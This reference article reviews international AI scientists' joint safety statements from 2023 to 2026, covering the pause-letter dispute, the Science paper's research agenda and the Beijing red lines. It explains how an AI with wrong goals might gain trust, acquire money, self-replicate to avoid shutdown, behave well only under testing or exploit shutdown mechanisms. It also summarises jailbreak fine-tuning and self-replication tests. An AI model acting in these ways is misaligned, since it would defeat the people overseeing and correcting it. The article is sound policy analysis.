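# Joint statements by international AI scientists on safety research priorities, 2023 to 2026

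## What the joint statements are, and the 2023 dispute over present and future harms

Joint statements on AI safety are signed texts in which scientists from several countries set out which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most and what research those risks need. The practice took hold in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments and companies don't have to act on the statements, so any influence they have comes from the standing of the scientists who sign them, many of whom live in countries that compete over AI, above all China and the United States.

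The main joint statements are eight texts. Five came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of invited scientists, mainly Chinese and Western. The other three are a paper in the journal *Science* and two reports from conferences that Singapore hosted. Professors Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first IDAIS meeting, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

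- October 2023: IDAIS statement from Ditchley Park, near Oxford
- March 2024: IDAIS statement from Beijing
- May 2024: "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in *Science*
- September 2024: IDAIS statement from Venice
- May 2025: first Singapore Consensus, after a conference in April
- July 2025: IDAIS statement from Shanghai
- April 2026: IDAIS statement from London
- July 2026: second Singapore Consensus, after a conference in May

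### How each form reaches agreement

An IDAIS statement is a short text that participants write and sign at a closed meeting. In London they did both during the three-day conference (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Participants can negotiate the wording or decline to sign, but outsiders see only the final text. The meetings are modelled on "track II" diplomacy, in which private individuals from rival countries discuss matters that their governments also negotiate. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on the literature about such talks to advise organisers of AI safety meetings. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

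Co-authoring a paper carries more responsibility than signing a statement. By convention, every author answers for the whole text, including its evidence and references, and an editor outside the group has to accept it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared online in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024.

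A planning committee of eight drafted the 2025 Singapore report from more than a dozen existing research agendas and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it several times after written and in-person comments, looking for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers" (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes much the same procedure, starting from the 2025 text. Participants do not sign the reports but are listed as contributors, under a note that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. Neither report has a section for dissent, so a reader cannot tell which objections changed the text and which the editors left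 out. Being listed as a contributor is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than signing an IDAIS statement.

### Surveys and Delphi studies

In a survey, each expert answers the same questions alone, and the researchers publish the spread of answers, so minority views stay visible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses a survey of AI experts to study their disagreement ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe). The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects answers over several rounds. The experts rate each item separately and anonymously, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the group's ratings, and the experts may then revise their own. The final report gives the remaining spread and usually lists the items on which the panel failed to agree.

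Like Delphi, the Singapore procedure has rounds of feedback. But it lacks Delphi's anonymity, which protects junior participants from famous ones, and its ratings, which let outsiders measure how much the participants agreed.

This difference affects what we can infer from the eight texts. Suppose ninety of a hundred experts think a risk is urgent and ten think it is a distraction. A survey would show ninety per cent calling it urgent. A statement that needs every signature might leave the risk out, or describe it so loosely that all hundred could accept the wording while meaning different things by it. An omission from a joint statement is therefore poor evidence that the signatories think a matter unimportant. Inclusion is better evidence that they think it important, especially when they come from rival states and had some reason not to agree.

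### What a signature is worth

The most direct evidence of what signatories believe concerns the "pause letter" of March 2023, which is not one of the eight joint statements. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them in conversation. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and another signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and because, as Benjamin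 Rosman told the interviewers, "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Struckman and Kupiec wrote this for a university course, and their respondents are few and self-selected, so the proportions mean little. But Vardi's case shows that someone can sign a letter while deeply disagreeing with it. The Future of Life Institute also warned, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that its explanations of the letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

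The IDAIS statements probably match their signatories' beliefs more closely than letters circulated by email do. People who receive a finished letter can only sign or decline, while people who spend three days drafting a page can change it. But selection happens earlier, when the organisers choose whom to invite, so readers cannot tell from the signatures alone whether unanimity reflects the state of the science or the guest list.

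### The pause letter and its critics

The same letter started the dispute that forms the background to all eight texts. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, demanded a public and verifiable halt of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It said governments should impose the halt if the laboratories would not stop. It objected mainly to the speed of development, arguing that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that choices of that size should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits. The institute also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public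 money for safety research.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, was the first item in the letter's list of supporting research. "Stochastic parrot" is their term for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them, and their concerns included biased training data and the energy that large models consume. All four objected to the letter in a joint statement on 31 March. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter set out priorities and a narrative that served FLI's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously,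 and that citing people implies only that they support the sentence with the citation.

Tegmark had a point, since the text does mention propaganda and the loss of jobs. But it presents them as things society might choose to allow ("Should we automate away all the jobs"), while the critics saw them as things companies were already doing to people.

The fullest version of their case came from Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They began with harms that have identifiable victims: wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, deepfake pornography, and traumatic, badly paid data-labelling work. Someone is responsible for each of these harms, and regulators could act on them now. They argued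 that talk of extinction draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while the companies engaging in it get away with voluntary promises. They added that much of the evidence for dangerous capabilities came from company papers that outsiders could not check.

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs states to compete for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. According to the editorial, this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

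Hanna and Bender's premise that language models cannot reason has held up poorly. Their article compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy. By 2026, Casper and Mindermann were reporting models that beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to weapons. The rest of Hanna and Bender's argument does not depend on that premise, because a face-recognition error can put an innocent person in jail whether or not any machine can reason.

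### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pause letter had contained dozens of lines that people like Vardi could disagree with. CAIS kept its statement short so that experts who took the worst risks seriously could say so and see how many others did.

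The best argument for the statement concerns timing. Rosman told Struckman and Kupiec that with most software, one releases a version, sees what goes wrong and revises it, but with AI there may be a future "where you only have one shot". If that is even moderately likely, waiting for evidence of the harm means waiting too long. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS director Dan Hendrycks compared the situation to pandemics, which the public ignored until COVID-19. The release also affirms that it is crucial to address the harms people already suffer. Defending the statement therefore required only the belief that a permanent loss deserves some preparation in advance, not that present harms are small.

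*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied sharply a day later. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to a pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power that were then under way. It added that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This objection is too hasty as a criticism of the statement, since governments can reasonably prepare for a pandemic in years when there isn't one, but it is much harder to answer when applied to the chief executives who signed and kept building AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a scholarly look back at both texts, records that other critics also complained that some of the most prominent signatories had the power to enact a pause themselves.

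Several people refused to choose between present and future harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argued that work on current problems could help prevent the extreme ones. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous. Many of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec worried less about extinction than about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, concerns close to those of the critics.

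Hardly anyone denied that the present harms were real. People disagreed about whether attention to extreme risks takes away attention that present harms need, and about who gets to set the agenda. The first is a question of fact, and in 2023 both sides mostly argued it without measurements. The second bears on the joint statements because the series began with people from one side of the dispute. Bengio, Russell and Zhang all signed the extinction statement about five months before they convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yao.

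### A scale for present harms

To follow how far the eight texts take in the critics' concerns, the later sections use a three-level scale. It is this reference's own reading aid and has no standing in the literature. For each of eight harms, a text gets one of three readings:

- absent: the body of the text has no mention of the harm;
- named: the harm appears as an example, a reason or an object of policy, without a request for research on it;
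- research priority: the text includes a request for specific research to measure, prevent or repair the harm.

The table applies the scale to the pause letter, leaving out its reference list.

| Harm | What it covers | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Biased output, or automated decisions that disadvantage a group | absent |
| Labour | Lost jobs, worse pay and conditions, including those of data labellers | named |
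| Privacy | Surveillance, and the collection or leaking of personal data | absent |
| False information | Propaganda, fabricated news, convincing errors | named |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Deepfake pornography and material showing the abuse of children | absent |
| Mental health | Dependence on chatbots, encouragement of delusion or self-harm | absent |
| Environmental cost | Energy, water and emissions | absent |
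| Concentration of power | Control of AI, and of what it brings, by a few firms or states | named |

The extinction statement scores "absent" eight times on the same scale, as one would expect of a single sentence about extinction. Length and purpose affect every document's scores. A one-page statement from a meeting about extreme risks has little room for wage theft, and both Singapore reports exclude policy research, which would include most work on the concentration of power. The scale also does not measure depth, so one line asking for a study and a whole chapter of proposed studies both count as a research priority.

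## October 2023 to May 2024: the Ditchley Park statement and the Science paper

The first IDAIS meeting was held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, organised it with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private conversations across political divides. The participants published their statement on 31 October, just before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) lists informing such talks between governments among the meeting's purposes, along with helping to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The text later became known as the IDAIS-Oxford statement, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy under that name (IDAIS,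 2023).

The one-page statement moves from near-term dangers to more distant ones. The signatories wrote that people can easily get round the safety filters developers build into AI systems, and that the systems produce convincing misinformation. They warned that the systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future ones might escape human control altogether, and even systems that do what their designers intend could destabilise institutions or take power from them. The signatories concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. CHAI published the text in English and Chinese. The Chinese version has *jiang*, "will", where the English has "may", which turns the warning into a prediction, though this may only be a translator's choice.

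Good evidence supported the remark about safety filters. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* described a preprint from that autumn by researchers in Shanghai and Santa Barbara, who further trained five families of open-weight models on just 100 malicious examples. This took one hour on a single processor. Afterwards the models produced harmful content but remained about as useful as before for everything else.

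### Registration, audits and shutdown

The signatories wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies and derivatives, so that governments could see what was being built. They did not specify the threshold, and it would have been hard to set. Capability is harder to measure than the number of chips in a data centre, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Deciding whether a model's creation must be registered therefore depends on a forecast of its capabilities.

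Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to undergo independent audits of their information security and the safety of their models. Developers would hand over their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system will behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are especially useful because a wrong one shows that the company doesn't understand its model, and outsiders can find this out without looking inside it.

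China already had rules of this general kind. Concordia AI noted that the government ran algorithm registration and security reviews, but that these did not focus on frontier safety. Their focus can be seen in a draft standard from 11 October 2023, which lists 31 security items, including discriminatory content and content that violates "socialist core values". Under the draft, a generative AI service would have to pass at least 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions. China could therefore have partly met the Ditchley Park demands by widening its existing reviews.

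The most drastic demand was that operators immediately terminate any AI system that crosses a red line, including all copies. The signatories also wanted governments to cooperate in building and keeping the ability to do this. They recommended defining red lines but did not name any, and the next meeting, in Beijing, took up that task. Before release, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that the system will not cross the lines. The Chinese version requires developers to prove this in order to obtain regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence. Russell also took the strict view, telling CHAI that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

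The shutdown rule seems unworkable for a model that anyone can download. The signatories knew that such copies exist, since they wanted them registered. But once thousands of people have a model on their own machines, no government can be sure of shutting down every copy. The rule therefore seems to require that developers never release the weights of a model that might later turn out to cross a line, though the signatories did not call for this.

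### What "near-term" leaves out

Of the eight present harms on the three-level scale, only false information appears in the statement. The line about AI disempowering institutions comes close to concentration of power but doesn't mention a few firms or states gaining control, so concentration of power is rated "absent" here.

The meeting's purpose explains the gaps better than Chinese sensitivities do. The organisers had brought people together to discuss worst cases, and the signatories used the phrase "near-term risks" for what *malicious* people do with AI. Most of Bender and Hanna's examples involve no malicious user. They involve firms and public bodies using AI in the ordinary way, which the Ditchley Park text has no category for. Chinese objections are an unlikely reason for the gaps because President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced on 18 October 2023, called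 for stronger privacy and for preventing bias and discrimination, so Chinese participants could have signed a sentence about either.

### From preprint to Science

A week earlier, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had appeared. It was longer than the Ditchley Park statement and did not come out of a meeting. Six of its 24 authors also signed the statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) dates the preprint to 24 October and describes it as a consensus paper.

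In a comment under Bengio and colleagues' text on the web forum LessWrong, one co-author thought it was the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do other than pause AI, and liked that it had "no participation from industry". That is true only in that no company took part as an organization. According to the acknowledgments in the later version, co-author Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driving technology, and Pieter Abbeel had co-founded the robotics firm Covariant. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the group had written the manuscript.

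*Science* published the revised paper as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for arguments about policy. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) noted that the release coincided with the next AI summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. Trevor Darrell of Berkeley had joined, bringing the number of authors to 25. The paper is four pages long, and the Scopus database had counted 232 citations of it by May 2026.

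Bengio and his co-authors seem to have approved a late draft of the *Science* paper, but perhaps not every word that was printed. Answering a question on LessWrong about the author list, one co-author wrote that they had looked into academic norms and found that "including him was likely the standard choice". As far as this co-author remembered, the others had not approved the final edits after that point either. The reply doesn't give a name, but the question was probably about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication and is honored in a tribute in the paper.

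The new title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, added the word "extreme". The preprint's abstract had begun "In this short consensus paper". The accepted manuscript kept that phrase but also acknowledged "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The abstract printed in *Science* dropped the phrase and kept the acknowledgement, but limited it to how to manage the risks. This is more accurate, since agreement among 25 people does not amount to a consensus in their field.

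The *Science* version added "extreme" to the paper's title but kept the warnings about ordinary harms. Both versions warn, in nearly the same words, that AI could "amplify social injustice", erode social stability and worsen inequality between countries. Both say that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already evident, and that addressing these harms or future risks is "not a question of either/or". The *Science* version cites six references for the passage on social harms, up from two. The additions include *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book about software that polices the poor, and a paper on measuring AI's social impact, co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who criticized the pause letter.

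The main change from the preprint to the *Science* version is in the research agenda, which went from five problems to nine. One of the nine is "Inclusive AI development", whereas none of the preprint's five was about bias or whose values AI should follow.

### How the authors get from fast progress to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues started by noting that, each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were providing 1.4 times as much computation for the same money, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these rates would give roughly ten times as much effective training each year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5) for as long as all three held. The efficiency figure came from a study of image recognition, so it may not apply to language models. Companies also had money for larger training runs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended 2022 with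 $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets, while OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Bengio and colleagues wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next".

They then described how such a system might come to pursue undesirable goals. Someone could give it these goals on purpose, or developers could do so by accident, because the reward signal used in training only roughly matches their intention. For example, a system rewarded when users approve of its answers may learn to win approval instead of being right. Training data also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may behave differently in a new one.

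A capable AI system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gain people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself to other servers so that nobody could switch it off. Computer worms already copy themselves between computers without any intelligence. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" acknowledged that some of the failures it warned about had appeared "only in theory or lab experiments".

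"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" describes a last route to loss of control that doesn't require a scheming machine. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check every AI decision will lose to one that doesn't, and the same goes for armies and governments. Each cuts back on checking because its rivals do, and AI systems end up in positions that no one decided to give them. I think this is the strongest part of the paper because it relies on very little besides competition, which everyone has seen at work.

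### The nine research problems

The authors sorted their problems into two sets. Progress on the first five would make AI itself reliably safe.

- **Oversight and honesty.** People who train a system can only reward answers that look right to them. More capable systems get better at producing answers that look right and are false, so researchers need ways to check work that the checkers could not have done themselves.
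- **Robustness.** AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations. Making models larger cures some of this, but other weaknesses stay or get worse. One study in the reference list found ways to beat Go programs that play at a superhuman level.
- **Interpretability and transparency.** Developers could test large models only by trial and error, and larger models are harder to interpret. The authors wanted researchers to learn how the models work inside.
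- **Inclusive AI development.** AI needs methods to reduce bias and to "integrate the values of the many populations it will affect". The authors cite social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. That field is best known for proofs that no method meets every reasonable condition, so this problem may have no clean solution.
- **Emerging challenges.** Future systems might seize control of the channel that delivers their reward, or exploit weaknesses in the mechanism for shutting them down.

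The other four problems concern what governments need in order to regulate AI in proportion to its risk, and what protects society when safety measures fail.

Evaluating dangerous capabilities comes first and gets the most space. A test can show that a model is able to hack into a network, but not that it is unable to, because a slightly different prompt or some extra training may bring the ability out. A regulator who relies on such tests has to stop developers well short of any red line, as an engineer with a poor estimate of a bridge's strength has to set a low weight limit. Better tests would allow smaller safety margins, so companies would also benefit from this research.

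Evaluating alignment means finding out whether a system would *use* a dangerous ability. Watching its behaviour may not be enough, since an advanced system might behave well only while it is being tested. Risk assessment also covers the society around the system, because the same ability does more damage where hospitals run old software. Resilience here means tools to detect and defend against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" predicts that AI will eventually get past any defence that humans make. Defences would then have to use AI themselves, and they would be of little use until that AI is safe, so resilience, the ninth problem, depends on solving the first five.

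Bengio and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time. They added that if safety remained too difficult, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop competitors from cutting corners.

### Governance that depends on capability

The *Science* paper could not settle the disagreement over how soon very capable AI will arrive, so it proposes that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who expect AI to stall have little reason to oppose a strict rule that they think will never apply. But somebody has to notice when a system reaches the trigger, and the paper explains earlier how easily tests miss things.

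"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for national institutions with technical experts, the authority to act fast, and far more money than almost any government planned to give them. It also recommends that regulators protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, register frontier systems and monitor how developers use supercomputers. The preprint called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before release. The *Science* version calls for outside auditors to be on site from the start of development, with permission to train the model further and "white-box" access, which lets them examine its internal workings.

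The largest addition in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is the safety case, a practice taken from aviation, medical devices and defence software. The company sets out the possible hazards, describes its protections, and argues from evidence that the system will stay within acceptable limits. Its claims have to be specific enough to refute. Governments set the limits, employ experts to examine the argument, and hold the developer liable if the claims later prove false. The paper favours this over government testing alone because developers know their own systems best and governments might not build up enough expertise in time. It also describes safety cases as politically realistic, since it is easy to show that a system with limited abilities is safe.

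For a very capable system, though, requiring a safety case would have been close to a ban. If nobody could rule out dangerous abilities by testing or determine a model's aims by examining its internals, no developer could honestly have completed a safety case for a system that might have such abilities. The requirement would have stopped the most capable systems for as long as the research took, rather than for the six months proposed in the pause letter.

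Other measures would apply to exceptionally capable systems, such as those that could evade human control. Governments should be ready to license their development, limit their autonomy in important social roles, and require security that can keep out hackers working for states. They should also be ready to "halt" development and deployment, whereas the preprint used the word "pause" and covered only development. Developers would be legally responsible for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Until such rules existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, stating the safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their systems.

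### One third of the budget for safety

Both groups wanted a third of AI research and development (R&D) spending to go to safety, but their wording varied. The preprint called on big technology companies and public funders to put a third or more of what they spend on AI R&D towards "ensuring safety and ethical use". At Ditchley Park, the signatories asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI R&D budget on "AI safety", without mentioning ethics. They asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Chinese version of the statement specifies safety *research*. In *Science*, the money is for the nine research problems as well as safety and ethical use.

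The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, then loosened the wording further. Its press release, in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, describes the proposal as companies and funders investing "at least one-third of their budgets", which for a company like Alphabet would include the cost of running its search engine.

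Suppose an imaginary company spends $900 million a year on AI R&D, of which $18 million, or 2 per cent, goes to safety. To raise safety's share to a third without changing the total, it has to move $282 million from other work, bringing safety spending to $300 million. If it leaves the other $882 million alone and pays for safety with new money, it has to raise safety spending to $441 million, a third of the new $1,323 million total. The demand covers both cases, although only the first slows capabilities research.

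"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also described the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". In the example, safety would get $300 million and everything else $600 million. Safety and capabilities funding would be comparable only if a good part of that $600 million counts as spending on something other than capabilities, such as turning models into products.

What counts as safety makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the same company divides its spending as follows, with each row adding one more kind of work to the total.

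| What the company counts as safety | Total | Share of $900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities | $45 million | 5% |
| Also information security and monitoring for misuse | $120 million | 13% |
| Also work on bias and privacy | $180 million | 20% |
| Also training the model on human feedback | $300 million | 33% |

Under the broadest definition, the company already meets the demand. Training on human feedback is hard to classify because it makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests and also makes it a better product. The target also depends on what counts as research spending. If $600 million of the $900 million pays for computing, and the accountants book that as infrastructure instead of research, the target falls from $300 million to $100 million. Neither group asked companies to publish the figures that outsiders would need to check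 any of this.

The *Science* paper gives one figure for the starting point, an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, based on counts made between 2022 and early 2024. The number of papers is a poor guide to spending, because a theoretical paper may cost a few months' salary while one experiment on a large model can cost millions, and companies don't publish everything they do. The gap between 2 per cent of papers and the target of a third of the budget therefore doesn't measure how far companies were from that target.

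The demand is vague, but it has one advantage over a fixed sum, which is that a company that doubles its spending on capabilities must also double its spending on safety. Concordia AI called the demand "a powerful proposal" and expected the standing of the Chinese convenors to make it more attractive in China.

### The two texts on the three-level scale

The table includes the preprint so that the effect of the revision is visible.

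| Harm | Ditchley Park statement | Preprint (2023) | *Science* paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | absent | named | research priority |
| Labour | absent | absent | absent |
| Privacy | absent | named | named |
| False information | named | research priority | research priority |
| Sexual abuse imagery | absent | absent | absent |
| Mental health | absent | absent | absent |
| Environmental cost | absent | absent | absent |
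| Concentration of power | absent | named | named |

Some of these readings are close calls. False information counts as a "research priority" in the preprint only because the item on oversight and honesty covers false but convincing output. The *Science* paper fits that label more clearly because it calls for defences against influence operations. Privacy counts as named because both versions mention "pervasive surveillance", and concentration of power because both warn about AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors". The paper mentions human workers as a slower and more expensive alternative to AI, and warns that replacing them could lead to loss of control. It doesn't discuss what happens to the people who lose their jobs, although even the pause letter had mentioned it.

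Discrimination is the only harm given higher priority in the second version than in the first. The change rests on a single sentence, but that sentence put bias among the problems on which the paper recommended that companies spend a third of their research money.

### Objections and replies

Critics mostly objected to warnings of this kind in general, and the authors replied in press releases and essays as well as in the paper. One familiar complaint is that regulation stifles innovation. In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), one author called this "ridiculous" and added that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. That comparison counts rules but ignores what they cost. The paper answers the complaint better by proposing to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research and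 to focus regulation on the few systems that need billion-dollar supercomputers.

Others find the scenarios too much like science fiction. Jan Brauner, a co-author, replied through the University of Oxford that spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet also went from science fiction to reality within years. His examples are selective, since many other inventions from science fiction never arrived. But they do show that sounding like fiction is no evidence against a prediction, and he needed to show only that to argue for preparing in advance.

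The most important objection in the 2023 dispute concerns priorities. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that highly intelligent AI could pose extreme risks but holds that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, addressed a similar complaint, that long-term risks distract from present human rights concerns. His general response to arguments for not worrying is that, with so much at stake, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That responds to people who see no danger, but it doesn't settle the matter with people who see the danger and would still put additional money toward other problems.

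Bengio and colleagues replied more directly in the *Science* paper, arguing that present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions, so work on one helps with the other. This is plainly right in some cases. A hiring program that learns to prefer men and an advanced system that learns the wrong goal both go wrong because the training signal failed to capture what people wanted, and an auditor with access to a model's internals can look for either fault. But understanding a frontier model's internals does not help a warehouse worker whose employer uses simple software to cut his paid hours. He needs a labour inspector, which none of the paper's proposals would provide.

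## 2024: red lines in Beijing and safety assurance in Venice

Scientists at the second IDAIS meeting named five red lines, after the Ditchley Park signatories had recommended red lines without specifying any. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held the meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. According to the organisers' notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists settled their text on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The notice says the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

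IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". It offered the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to add to it at later meetings.

### The five red lines

The first red line, on autonomous replication or improvement, rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building a new system of similar or greater ability. Researchers can test copying by telling a model to make a working copy of itself on another machine, but they have reached opposite conclusions. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), while OpenAI and Google were reporting the lowest level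 of risk for their own models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) attributes such differences partly to method. Earlier evaluators had split replication into subtasks and found that models failed some of them, whereas the newer test gave models the whole task. *SOCK* (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with graded levels, though someone still has to decide which level crosses the red line. The eight models it tested succeeded in 65 per cent of model-task pairings.

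"Approval and assistance" is harder to interpret. If an engineer approves an automated training run and then leaves it to run, the system has had approval but no assistance, so on a literal reading it has crossed the line. Improvement is also harder to test than copying. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and asked some of them about the Beijing wording. One objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a regulator can check whether a model scores above 80 per cent on a test of AI research, but a model might be harmless above that score or dangerous below it. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, so the objection didn't come mainly from people who doubted the danger.

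The red line on power seeking forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". To apply it, a tester would need a record of everything the system acquired (money, passwords, computing time, authority over people) and a standard for how much its task required, which the signatories did not give. An AI agent told to run a profitable business will gather money and customers, so whether it crosses the line depends on what counts as "unduly". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five kinds of frontier risk, but not power seeking. The first edition, from 2025, covered two more. One of these, collusion, comes close to power seeking, since it involves several AI agents working together to cheat people out of assets or information.

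On weapons, the signatories wrote that AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Measuring an increase requires comparing similar people who attempt the same task with and without the AI. Testers can't ask them to build a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks, such as finding the mistakes in a laboratory protocol. The result also depends on who the "actors" are, because a model may help a first-year student a great deal and a virologist hardly at all. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-authors conceded that weapons advice is difficult to define clearly for this reason. The word "design" also leaves out building weapons. The reference to the two conventions covers building biological and chemical weapons, but the statement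 has no similar clause for nuclear ones.

The fourth red line concerns systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers can have a model attack a practice network, and Liu and colleagues used 32 of these environments. But nobody loses money on a practice network, so testers have to estimate the losses the same attack would cause on a real one. The signatories didn't say whose losses count as serious, and a loss that closes a village clinic would barely affect a bank. They also didn't say whether an attack is autonomous if a person picks the target and the AI does the rest.

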